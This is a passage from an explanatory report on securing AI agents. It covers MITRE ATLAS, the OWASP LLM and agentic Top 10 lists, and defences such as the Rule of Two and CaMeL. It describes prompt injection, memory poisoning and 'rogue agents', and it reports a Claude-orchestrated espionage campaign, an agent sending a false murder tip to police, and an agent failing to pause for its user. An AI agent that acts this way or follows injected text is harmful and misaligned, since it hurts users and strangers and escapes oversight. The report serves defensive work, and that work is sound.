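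The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). The clearest example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, which had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum score of 100. Its operators used 30 techniques. The median was 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least 30, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

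The campaign was unusual because Claude carried out the steps itself, choosing what to do next and what data to collect, while people stepped in only at a few key moments. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) points out that ATT&CK had no entry for this kind of orchestration. A list of techniques would look the same whether a team of people carried them out over a month or an agent did so in an afternoon.

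It is less obvious that a catalogue of techniques should record whether a person or an AI agent chose the next step. A company has to cancel a stolen password either way. But an agent may use the password within seconds, which matters to a company that relies on staff reading alerts the next morning. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing tactics. When Anthropic published the report, it was discussing the idea with MITRE.

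The evidence for a growing threat is weaker. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the increase. The risk score is also Anthropic's own. It includes the model's contribution, so attackers who give the model more of the work will tend to score higher almost by definition.

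Comparing these results with later ones will take some care. About 55 percent of the accounts used a technique called "Impair Defenses", which MITRE removed in version 19 and divided among new entries. MITRE published a table for converting older records.

### Maturity, likelihood and accidents

A company choosing between defences would like to know how often each technique occurs. ATLAS gives no frequencies. Since September 2025 it has instead labelled techniques by the evidence behind them:

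- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a test or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

MITRE's OpenClaw report treats this label as "a proxy for real-world likelihood", but it is a rough one. A technique that one criminal used once has the same label as one that criminals use every day. The label also depends on whether anyone could have seen the technique in use. In release 2026.07, searching preprints for information about a target is labelled demonstrated, but searching journals and conference papers is labelled only feasible. Attackers who can read preprints can surely read journals and conference papers too, and neither kind of search leaves much for the victim to find.

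The labels are also based on few case studies. Trend Micro, a security company that contributed one, counted only 31 that MITRE had accepted since 2020. Some describe serious crimes, such as an attack on a tax authority's face recognition system that caused losses of more than $77 million. Others, like the four on OpenClaw, describe work by researchers. Researchers want to publish what they find, while a company that has lost money to an attacker may prefer to keep quiet. A technique can therefore be well documented because it is common or because it makes a good demonstration.

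ATLAS has no category for harm without an attacker. All 16 of its tactic definitions begin with something "the adversary" is doing. When the office assistant sends out a contract with no attacker involved, the event resembles exfiltration through an agent's tool, and an investigator who classifies it that way may waste days looking for an intruder.

The mitigations are still useful in such a case. For exfiltration through an agent's tools, MITRE recommends that a person approve the agent's actions. An employee who has to approve each outgoing contract can stop this one without knowing whether the assistant is sending it because of a stranger's email or by its own mistake.

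## Ranked lists of risks for AI applications

ATLAS catalogues more than a hundred techniques but doesn't record how often attackers use each one. A small team about to launch a chatbot needs a shorter, ranked list. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is best known for its Top 10 list of risks to web applications, and it has a similar list for applications built on large language models (LLMs). The third and latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

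The list has no legal force. But Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, reports that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, so a change in the ranking can affect what suppliers have to show their customers.

### The ten entries

| 2026 rank | Entry | What it covers | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intent, including instructions hidden in images or audio | 1 |
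| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel, such as an answer, a log or a call to a tool | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or add-on from a supplier is unsafe or is not what it appears to be | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the model or with data it uses, to change how it behaves | 4 |
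| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use of the model stops the service, runs up a huge bill or lets someone clone the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | A wrong answer looks credible enough for a person or a program to act on it | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | An outsider obtains the system prompt or other material that the application gives the model out of the user's sight | 7, as "system prompt leakage" |
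| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The software that finds relevant documents, by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, has a flaw | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | The application passes the model's output to another program without checking it | 5 |

The ninth entry, the least familiar, covers attacks on document search, which can work even when the documents contain no instructions for the model. According to SC Media, if one system serves several companies, for example, an attacker may be able to infer what is in another customer's files even though the login system works properly.

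Unbounded consumption rose the furthest in the ranking. An attacker can spend almost nothing on a request that costs the application's owner a lot to answer, and agents make the imbalance worse. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told the security company ReversingLabs that one request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, because an agent may call the model repeatedly, run code and retry failed steps.

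Improper output handling fell furthest, even though OWASP widened the entry to include insecure code from AI coding assistants. Advait Patel, a security engineer, thought it fell because the entries above it had become more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". A ranking shows only relative positions, so the order would stay the same if every risk on the list doubled.

OWASP added new kinds of attack to existing entries because it thought that small new categories would fragment the list. The numbering still changed. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and now means unbounded consumption, so a test report that gives the number without the year is ambiguous.

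### Votes and incidents

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions by practitioners' votes alone. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers, programs that read the records and sort them into categories, and found that 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. It left the other 1,075, about 14 percent, out of the ranking. The vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter.

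The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people. They considered a quarter of the weight enough for the data to move an entry up or down a tier when the vote and the data differ widely.

These weights do not settle the order by themselves. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged each category's place in the vote (V) and its place by number of incidents (D):

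combined place = 0.75 × V + 0.25 × D

Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. If those places were tenth and second, its combined place is 8. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten by incidents, so its combined place is at least 3.5. OWASP found that the vote and the incident record agree on sensitive information disclosure. If it was second in both, its combined place is 2, ahead of prompt injection. OWASP therefore probably combined something more detailed than places, such as how strongly people voted for each category, and this choice may have decided which risk came first.

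The count also mixes records from vulnerability databases, which usually describe flaws in products, with records from harm databases, which describe events. Attackers may have used a given flaw a thousand times or never. Neither kind of count measures damage, although some readers have treated it that way. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by the security company Mend.io, concludes that the "most expensive" failures are those with no attacker. The incidents may show that such failures are common, but the count doesn't include their costs.

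Some of the people behind the list also work for companies that sell security products. Steve Wilson, who founded the list and co-led the new edition, is an executive at the security company Exabeam (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*). That doesn't make the votes wrong, but people tend to notice the risks they are paid to work on.

### Why prompt injection is still first

OWASP says prompt injection, its top risk, has few recorded incidents because teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the project leads call this a "defense effect".

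OWASP's explanation could well be true, but the public record cannot confirm it. If attackers make 10,000 attempts and defenders stop 99 percent of them, 100 succeed, and the record would look the same if attackers made only 100 attempts and nobody stopped any. The reasoning also risks being circular, because a high count would have shown that prompt injection was serious, and OWASP takes a low count to be consistent with the same conclusion.

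Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which makes it harder to attribute the low count to strong defences. Defences outside the model, such as limits on what it can do, could still explain it.

Several other explanations fit the figures, and each predicts something that researchers could check:

| Explanation | Why the count is low | What would support it |
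|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | Most attempts fail | Logs show many blocked attempts, and poorly defended companies suffer far more incidents than similar well-defended ones |
| Classification | Records name the result, such as leaked data, instead of the injection that caused it | Many incidents turn out to involve injection when researchers label both cause and effect |
| Gaps in the databases | Companies do not publish attacks on their own assistants | Confidential surveys or insurance claims show many more injections than public records do |
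| Poor detection | Victims do not notice the attack | Investigators find unreported injections in a random sample of old logs |
| Little interest from attackers | There are few attempts | Even poorly defended systems receive few attempts |

How incidents are classified could matter a lot. When a stranger's email gets the office assistant to send out a contract, the company sees a leaked contract. It may report the incident as "data disclosure", and a classifier that assigns one category to each incident would probably choose that one. The company may also never learn which email was responsible. If reports of injection tend to lack that kind of detail, they are more likely to be among the 1,075 that OWASP could not sort.

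Public records of software vulnerabilities have long been incomplete. In *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, Jericho (2015) criticised a news report of a surge in SQL injection because its figures ultimately came from CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. There was no guarantee that CVE covered every publicly disclosed flaw, and it could not cover those that nobody disclosed. Records of prompt injection are probably even less complete, because many of the vulnerable systems are assistants that companies have built for their own staff.

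Relabelling would be the easiest test because OWASP already has the records. Counting attempts would be more informative, but companies would have to share their logs. Of the five explanations, only a lack of interest from attackers would weaken the case for ranking prompt injection first, and attackers could quickly become more interested as companies give agents access to money and confidential files.

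The case for ranking prompt injection first does not depend only on incident counts. Developers still have no reliable way to keep instructions and data apart inside a language model, so every defence reduces the chance of a successful injection without removing it. OWASP therefore advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage a fooled model can do. The project leaders think they now have evidence for this advice. The incidents show that systems fail, but showing that limiting the damage works would require comparing systems that have such limits with similar systems that do not.

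### Entries that need no attacker

OWASP's 2025 edition treated misinformation mainly as a problem of people trusting fluent text too much. The new entry also covers programs and agents that act on a wrong answer. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it.

Nobody attacked that assistant or altered its model. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, the false report is a safety failure, and it does not fit neatly under confidentiality, integrity or availability. But an attacker can sometimes exploit such a fault. If the office assistant keeps referring customers to a web address that does not exist, a fraudster who notices can register the address and defraud customers who visit it.

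The incident record may exaggerate how common misinformation is compared with other failures. People who catch a chatbot in a false statement can report it to a database of AI harms, but a successful prompt injection may leave behind only an ordinary-looking email. A bias towards visible failures would raise the count for misinformation and lower the count for prompt injection, which could partly explain both disagreements between the vote and the record.

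Excessive agency has three causes, and a badly designed office assistant could have all of them. The assistant has excessive functionality if it only needs to read mail but can also send it. It has excessive permissions if it only needs to read the customer database but logs in with an account that can delete records. It has excessive autonomy if it can send a contract to an outsider without anyone's approval.

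OWASP defines the risk regardless of why the model misbehaves. If the assistant cannot send attachments outside the company, it cannot send a contract out that way, whether because of a stranger's hidden instruction or its own mistake.

OWASP's security list includes misinformation and excessive agency because OWASP sorts risks by how an application fails, whether or not anyone intended the failure. This suits developers, who can often use the same fix for accidents and attacks. For example, they can decide whether an assistant needs to send email without knowing whether a misuse of that ability would be accidental or deliberate. The difference matters more after a failure, when investigators need to know whether to look for an intruder.

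Qi and colleagues' contrast between the average and worst cases also applies within OWASP's list. Past incidents are reasonable evidence of how often ordinary mistakes happen, provided people report them, but much weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do next.

The rise of excessive agency to third place is fairly well supported. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, who calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. Respan reports that OWASP has the highest confidence in a different entry, sensitive information disclosure, but also attributes the rise of excessive agency to agreement between votes and incidents. According to NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a Japanese column on the new edition, OWASP added little to the text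 on excessive agency. The columnist concludes that an already foreseen problem has started to appear in practice.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own weaknesses, so restricting that agency will make the system less capable and less secure. He also argued that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it each time it runs.

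Maccherone is right that reviewing an agent once before launch does not settle how it will behave, but a company can remove a permission without predicting the agent's behaviour. If the office assistant has no access to payroll, it cannot leak salaries however it behaves. His first argument is stronger for an agent that repairs software, because that job needs wide access. OWASP's entry covers only agency beyond what the job requires, and people may disagree about how much agency repairing software requires.

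### The separate list for agents

OWASP published its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, although the list is dated 2026 (CyberSaint, *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*). OWASP's LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that take actions, can use tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. Utter (2026), in *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s*, describes the LLM list as covering the model layer and the agentic list as covering the execution layer, where actions happen.

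The agentic entries include:

- Goal hijacking: an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve.
- Tool misuse: the agent uses a tool it is allowed to use, but in a harmful way.
- Privilege abuse: someone exploits the permissions that the agent holds.
- Memory poisoning: an attacker plants something in the agent's memory that affects what it does later.
- Rogue agents: an agent departs from the task and limits its operator set.

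Goal hijacking and rogue agents matter more the longer a system works on its own. An agent that works for hours, choosing each step based on the results of the last, can drift far from its purpose before anyone checks it, while a chatbot that answers one question and stops has little time to drift.

"Rogue agents" is the entry closest to what worries many AI safety researchers. An agent might depart from its task because an attacker has compromised it, or because its training left it prone to ignoring a limit. Only the second case could be a control incident in NIST, NSA and CISA's sense. Singhal objects that an action is rogue only relative to somebody's policy. In practice, a company that has never written down what its agent may do will find it hard to tell whether the agent has gone rogue or is just pursuing its task too aggressively.

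The two lists overlap. Excessive agency ranks third on the list for models as components, but it is mostly about tools and permissions, which turn a component into an actor. OWASP advises people to read both lists, since many real incidents fall on the border between them.

### The office assistant in both lists

Mend.io suggests asking whether an AI component can use tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can change. The office assistant searches files and sends mail, so the agentic list applies to it even if it has no memory. It also has the weaknesses on the LLM list, because it is a language model inside an application.

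| What happens | LLM list | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email gets the assistant to send out a contract | Prompt injection, excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure | Goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse |
| The email also plants instructions in the assistant's memory | Prompt injection | Memory poisoning |
| The assistant sends the same contract with no attacker involved | Excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse, perhaps rogue agents |

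The rest of the LLM list also applies to the assistant. A plug-in from a careless supplier is a supply chain risk, and a flood of long emails can run up the bill. A rented model may already be poisoned, or someone may tamper with the documents in the file store. Hidden context exposure becomes a serious leak if the system prompt contains a password. A search index that doesn't check users' permissions may show a junior employee the directors' pay. Improper output handling could let the mail program run code that an attacker has hidden in a summary. The assistant might also give a customer the wrong renewal date, even without an attack.

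All ten risks apply to this company, but their order depends on how it has set up the assistant. If an employee has to approve every outgoing message and the file store holds only published brochures, excessive agency is a small risk and wrong answers to customers may be the largest. If the assistant can search every contract and send mail without approval, excessive agency should probably rank higher than third.

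### What the order leaves out

OWASP's ranking combines the experience of many companies, whereas a threat model describes a single company. The list does not specify who the attacker is, what they can reach, which assets matter most or how severe an individual flaw is. A hospital and a games company can use the same ten entries, but the most important ones may differ between them.

The entries also play different parts in an attack. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), part of a Chinese-language series on AI security, describes a diagram of three rings in OWASP's document. Attacks start in the outer ring and move towards the harm at the centre. The middle ring contains four amplifiers: hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, excessive agency and improper output handling. These usually make an attack worse rather than start it, although OWASP draws them with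 dashed outlines because each belongs in more than one ring. Eric infers that defenders should work outwards from the harm they can least tolerate, so the ranking is a poor guide to what to repair first.

Because the categories overlap, one fix can reduce several risks. Eric reviewed OWASP's recommended measures and found that those for six of the ten entries were largely based on the same few principles: giving the system no more access than it needs, checking permissions outside the model, and checking output before another program uses it. A company that ran a separate project for each entry would repeat some of the work.

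The way OWASP divides the categories also affects their rank. Suppose excessive agency had 900 recorded incidents, 300 from each of its three causes, and another category had 400. Excessive agency would rank higher as one entry, but if OWASP listed its causes separately, all three would rank below the other category.

OWASP has redrawn such boundaries before, when it folded the 2023 edition's separate entry for model theft into unbounded consumption. That category suits cloning a model by sending it a great many queries, but it fits poorly when a thief copies the weights from a server, since the thief may not use the model at all. Weight theft may be the most expensive loss possible for a company that develops its own models, but it has no obvious place among the ten entries.

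The cutoff at ten is also arbitrary. Prompt injection fell outside the top ten by incident count, so OWASP must have sorted incidents into more than ten categories and left at least one off the published list. The tenth and eleventh risks may differ very little, but OWASP publishes a page of advice only for the tenth, and customers include only the tenth in their questionnaires.

Respan suggests a more careful way to use the list in testing. For each entry, a company names the feature of its system that exposes it to the risk, such as the file search or the ability to send mail. If it cannot find one, either the risk does not apply or the company has overlooked part of its system. Testers should also mark as untested any entry they could not examine. For example, someone who only chats with the office assistant can learn a good deal about prompt injection but almost nothing about whether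 a supplier has tampered with the model.

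## Limiting what a manipulated AI agent can do

OWASP advises developers to accept that attackers will sometimes fool a model, and to limit the damage. To do that, developers have to find the system's trust boundaries, the points where data from an untrusted source reaches a part of the system that can act on it. A shopping website has one between the form visitors fill in and the order database, and programmers put checks there. In the office assistant, the boundary is inside the language model, which reads strangers' emails and can also search files and send mail. No check there is fully reliable.

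### Why a language model has no firm boundary

Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep a visitor's text separate from the database command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts what comes next in a single run of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C called comparing the two attacks dangerous. The comparison can lead experienced web developers to expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection, and there may never be one. Developers can label the untrusted text, or train the model to give less weight to any instructions in it. Both make an attack less likely to work, but they add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make.

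SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described. By then, many websites depended on databases and few had dealt with the weakness. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics in its own folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging information, and one customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the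 billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to specify which it was using. Engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources. Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a token for the debugging file, but could not give it a token for the billing file without having one.

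The office assistant is also a deputy, since it holds the company's permissions and receives text from strangers. Tymshare could repair its compiler, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limiting its actions with safeguards that do not rely on a model. An online exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", produced the simple principle that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

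By that principle, an assistant reading a customer's email could do only what the customer may do. It could perhaps fetch that customer's contract, but nobody else's. For a stranger's email, it could offer little more than the company's public brochures. David C suggests that language models may be a poor choice for systems where the risk left after such measures is unacceptable.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

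Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

A single email tool can supply all three, because an inbox holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and the tool can send replies. A tool that can request a web page or give the user a link to click can also send information out, so information may still leak if a company only turns off the "send" function.

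When researchers reported attacks of this kind, suppliers usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data could leave. Willison points out that suppliers cannot do this for people who combine tools from different companies, and tells those users to avoid the combination. He distrusts products that promise to detect 95 percent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Later research supports him. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

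Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a customer record. An agent that needs all three properties must have its actions approved by a person or validated by some other reliable means. A new session removes all earlier text from the model's context, including anything a stranger wrote.

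### What the office assistant would lose

Both rules allow an agent with only one of the abilities, so the table shows how they apply to larger combinations. "Allowed" in the trifecta column means only that the agent lacks one of the abilities needed for data theft, since the trifecta does not cover other kinds of harm.

| What the assistant can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two, unsupervised | What the employee loses |
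|---|---|---|---|
| Read outside email, search files and send mail (A, B, C) | Not allowed | Not allowed | Nothing |
| Read outside email and search files (A, B) | Allowed | Allowed | The assistant can draft a reply, but the employee has to send it |
| Read outside email and send mail (A, C) | Allowed | Allowed | The assistant cannot look up contracts or past correspondence, so it can answer only general questions |
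| Search files and send mail (B, C) | Allowed | Allowed | The assistant cannot read customers' emails, so the employee has to explain what each customer wants |
| Read outside email, search files and change customer records, but send nothing out (A, B, C) | Allowed | Not allowed | The employee has to send the replies |

The second row is probably the best trade-off for this company, because the assistant still does most of the work: it finds the contract and writes the answer. Meta discusses a similar email agent and would also let it send messages to trusted recipients, so the assistant could write to colleagues without asking.

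Untrusted text is hard to keep out. An employee can bring it back in by pasting a customer's email into a request, and a colleague can do so by forwarding one. The file store may also contain contracts that customers wrote. For a coding agent in the situation the fourth row describes, Meta suggests filtering everything the agent reads by author, which would catch a stranger's document in a trusted folder.

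An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The office assistant could work the same way on a long task, provided nobody could re-enable sending while the outside text was still in its context.

### Harm from permitted pairs

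In *Prompt injection*, a series on his blog, Willison (2025) welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers more than data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled the overlap between untrustworthy inputs and changing state "safe". An agent that combines the two can do harm even without access to private data, and an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system. An agent without B may write to and communicate with only those systems that do not matter to its user's security, such as an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

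The reply makes the rule consistent, but someone now has to decide which systems are sensitive. Suppose the office assistant can read outside email and send mail but cannot open files. A stranger who hijacked it could still send customers false payment details from the company's address. On Ayzenberg's reading, the company's mail account is probably a sensitive system, so the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. The setup in the third row of the table would then be safe only in a test environment, where it is of no use to customers.

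Meta's own example of this pair is less strict. Its research assistant runs in a restricted browser without the user's logins, but can fill in forms on any website. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police through a public web form. No attacker was involved, and Meta leaves agents' own mistakes outside the rule. But an attacker who hijacked a research assistant could cause the same kind of harm to strangers, because the Rule of Two mainly protects the agent's user.

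The pair in the second row can also cause losses. Even if an assistant cannot send anything, an email can lead it to give its own user the wrong account number for a supplier. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer as a lower-consequence outcome that the rule does not prevent. In an accounts department, it could be the most expensive outcome. The company can deal with it by taking account numbers only from its supplier records.

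### Asking a person to approve

A company that wants its assistant to have all three abilities can have an employee approve its actions. Suppose the assistant writes 60 messages a day and a careful check of the recipient, text and attachment takes 30 seconds. The employee then spends half an hour a day on checks, and nearly every message is fine. After a few weeks, many people will click "approve" without reading.

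Meta says its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. Security experts can make similar mistakes. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. Willison also considers it unfair to leave security decisions to ordinary users, who may be unable to judge them.

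Human supervision also depends on the software that prompts for it working properly. OpenAI designed the agent in its Atlas browser to pause on sensitive sites if the user looked at something else. When Willison tested this feature on GitHub and a banking site in October 2025, the agent carried on after he switched to another application.

Approval is more useful when it is rare. If the office assistant can write to addresses in the customer database without approval, an employee might have to check only three messages a day, each to an unfamiliar recipient, and would know to ask whether that recipient should receive it. Ordinary software must compare the addresses, because a hijacked model could wrongly classify a recipient as familiar. Meta still prefers human approval and conventional software checks for current uses, but is studying agents that supervise other agents. It accepts that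 human approval is poorly suited to some jobs, such as a process that runs in the background all night.

### Enforcing the boundary outside the model

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which puts the boundary in conventional software. CaMeL builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

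Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to send a customer the contract she requested in this morning's email. As Willison describes the design, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the contract's name and the customer's address, fetch the contract, and send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It does not show the email to the planning model.
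3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the contract's name and the address.
4. The interpreter tags both values as coming from an outsider's email. Anything the program derives from them gets the same tag.
5. Before sending the contract, the interpreter checks the company's policy. If contracts may go only to addresses in the customer database and this address is not there, it blocks the message or asks the employee.

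Instructions hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads them. The 2023 design already had this protection. But text in the email might still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, and the program would then send the contract to a stranger in a step that looks normal. CaMeL added the tags and the policy check to prevent that.

CaMeL's tags resemble Hardy's capabilities. A capability would have given a program at Tymshare the right to use a file, while a CaMeL tag records where a value came from and who may see it. Both designs keep the permission with the item it applies to, so the deputy does not have to work out whose authority it is using.

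An assistant built this way has all three of Meta's properties but may not need an employee to check every message. The policy check is arguably the kind of "reliable means of validation" that the Rule of Two allows in place of a person.

### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel systems. To simulate attacks, the testers plant an attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads.

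Tests by researchers other than CaMeL's designers have confirmed that it stops these attacks, but it also completes far fewer ordinary tasks. In *AgentSys* (2026), which used the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL cut successful attacks from about 31 percent to zero and the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.5 to 30 percent. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system that the paper introduces. Both papers promote a competitor and had to adapt CaMeL to their own test set-ups, so they may understate its performance. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences that filter text or reword the prompt.

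Some of the loss comes from planning in advance. An ordinary agent looks at each result before deciding what to do next, while CaMeL's planning model has to write a program for data it will never see. If the model isn't given the format of a tool's output, the program may fail. CaMeL also blocks some requests by design, such as "Do whatever the customer asks in her email", because the email would determine the agent's steps.

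CaMeL lowers the success rate less when the models are better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on 112 industrial tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. The success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and still fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests ran CaMeL without any security policies, so they left out step 5 of the contract example. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on the policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed. A company that wants to control where its contracts go should therefore probably expect to lose more than 13 points.

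Strong models also resist most of these attacks without CaMeL. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, the average attack success rate without CaMeL was 12.9 percent, but two older models accounted for nearly all of it. Attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 1.5 percent of 949 tasks and against GPT-5.5 in none. CaMeL could not improve on GPT-5.5's score, so a company using that model might question the benefit of adding it.

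But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in a large-scale test. Even on the fixed set, zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4 percent, or one in 250, and an attacker can easily send 250 emails. CaMeL's protection against added steps does not depend on the model recognising an attack, so an attacker cannot defeat it with better wording. Whether this protection is worth the lost tasks depends on what the assistant can reach. It is probably not worth it for an assistant that handles only brochures, but it may well be for one that can open every contract.

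### Where the guarantee ends

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents that each ran CaMeL, and found that the protection did not carry over. When one agent gives another a task, it may include text from an outsider, and the second agent treats the whole message as a trusted request. Only 0.2 percent of attacks succeeded on average, but all of them relied on this weakness. The researchers addressed it by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with the interpreter keeping outside data out of the instruction channel. This is roughly how a parameterised query keeps user input separate from a database command. The change reduced successful attacks to zero and lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average on the industrial tasks.

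False information can also mislead an agent that follows its plan exactly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model has to plan steps for many situations in advance, and the program chooses among those steps based on what the quarantined model sees. An attacker who controls part of the screen cannot add a step, but may be able to influence which prepared steps the agent takes. Policies help less here, because a rule can restrict "send email" much more easily than "click at this position". The adapted system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

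*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the assumption that the first request is trustworthy. That assumption can fail when an employee pastes a customer's email into a request, because the planning model reads the email too. Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secret data, and point out that its designers never proved it secure. They built an alternative with computer-checked proofs for its tracking. In the banking tests, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

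CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it starts. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, the check can reject a plan that has no approval step and report what is missing to the planning model. With CaMeL alone, the agent might do an hour of work before the interpreter blocked the last step.

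Companies may copy only part of CaMeL's design. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version that kept a policy based on the user's request but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. This version did not measurably reduce successful attacks. The result is weak evidence against CaMeL itself, but it is a good reason not to assume that a product "based on" CaMeL has the same protection.

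*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports much better results from a simpler way to divide the work. The researchers first tried 22,899 attacks on a single agent that could both read and send email, and 649 succeeded. They then had one agent read email and another send it, and the platform, rather than the model, prevented the reading agent from sending anything. Only two of the 649 attacks still worked, and none did once the reading agent could pass on only a sender, a subject and a summary.

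A small company could set up this split for its office assistant much more easily than it could install CaMeL. But the result probably overstates how well the split works, because the researchers chose the 649 attacks for their success against a single agent. An attacker who knew about the second agent would write attacks that target both, and the summary passed between them could carry such an attack because it comes from a model that has read a stranger's email.

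## Security controls and who must apply them

A security control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers a security risk. Two examples are splitting the office assistant into one agent that reads email and another that sends it, and requiring an employee to approve every outgoing contract. Someone has to set up each control, test it, and keep it in place even when colleagues complain that it slows the assistant down.

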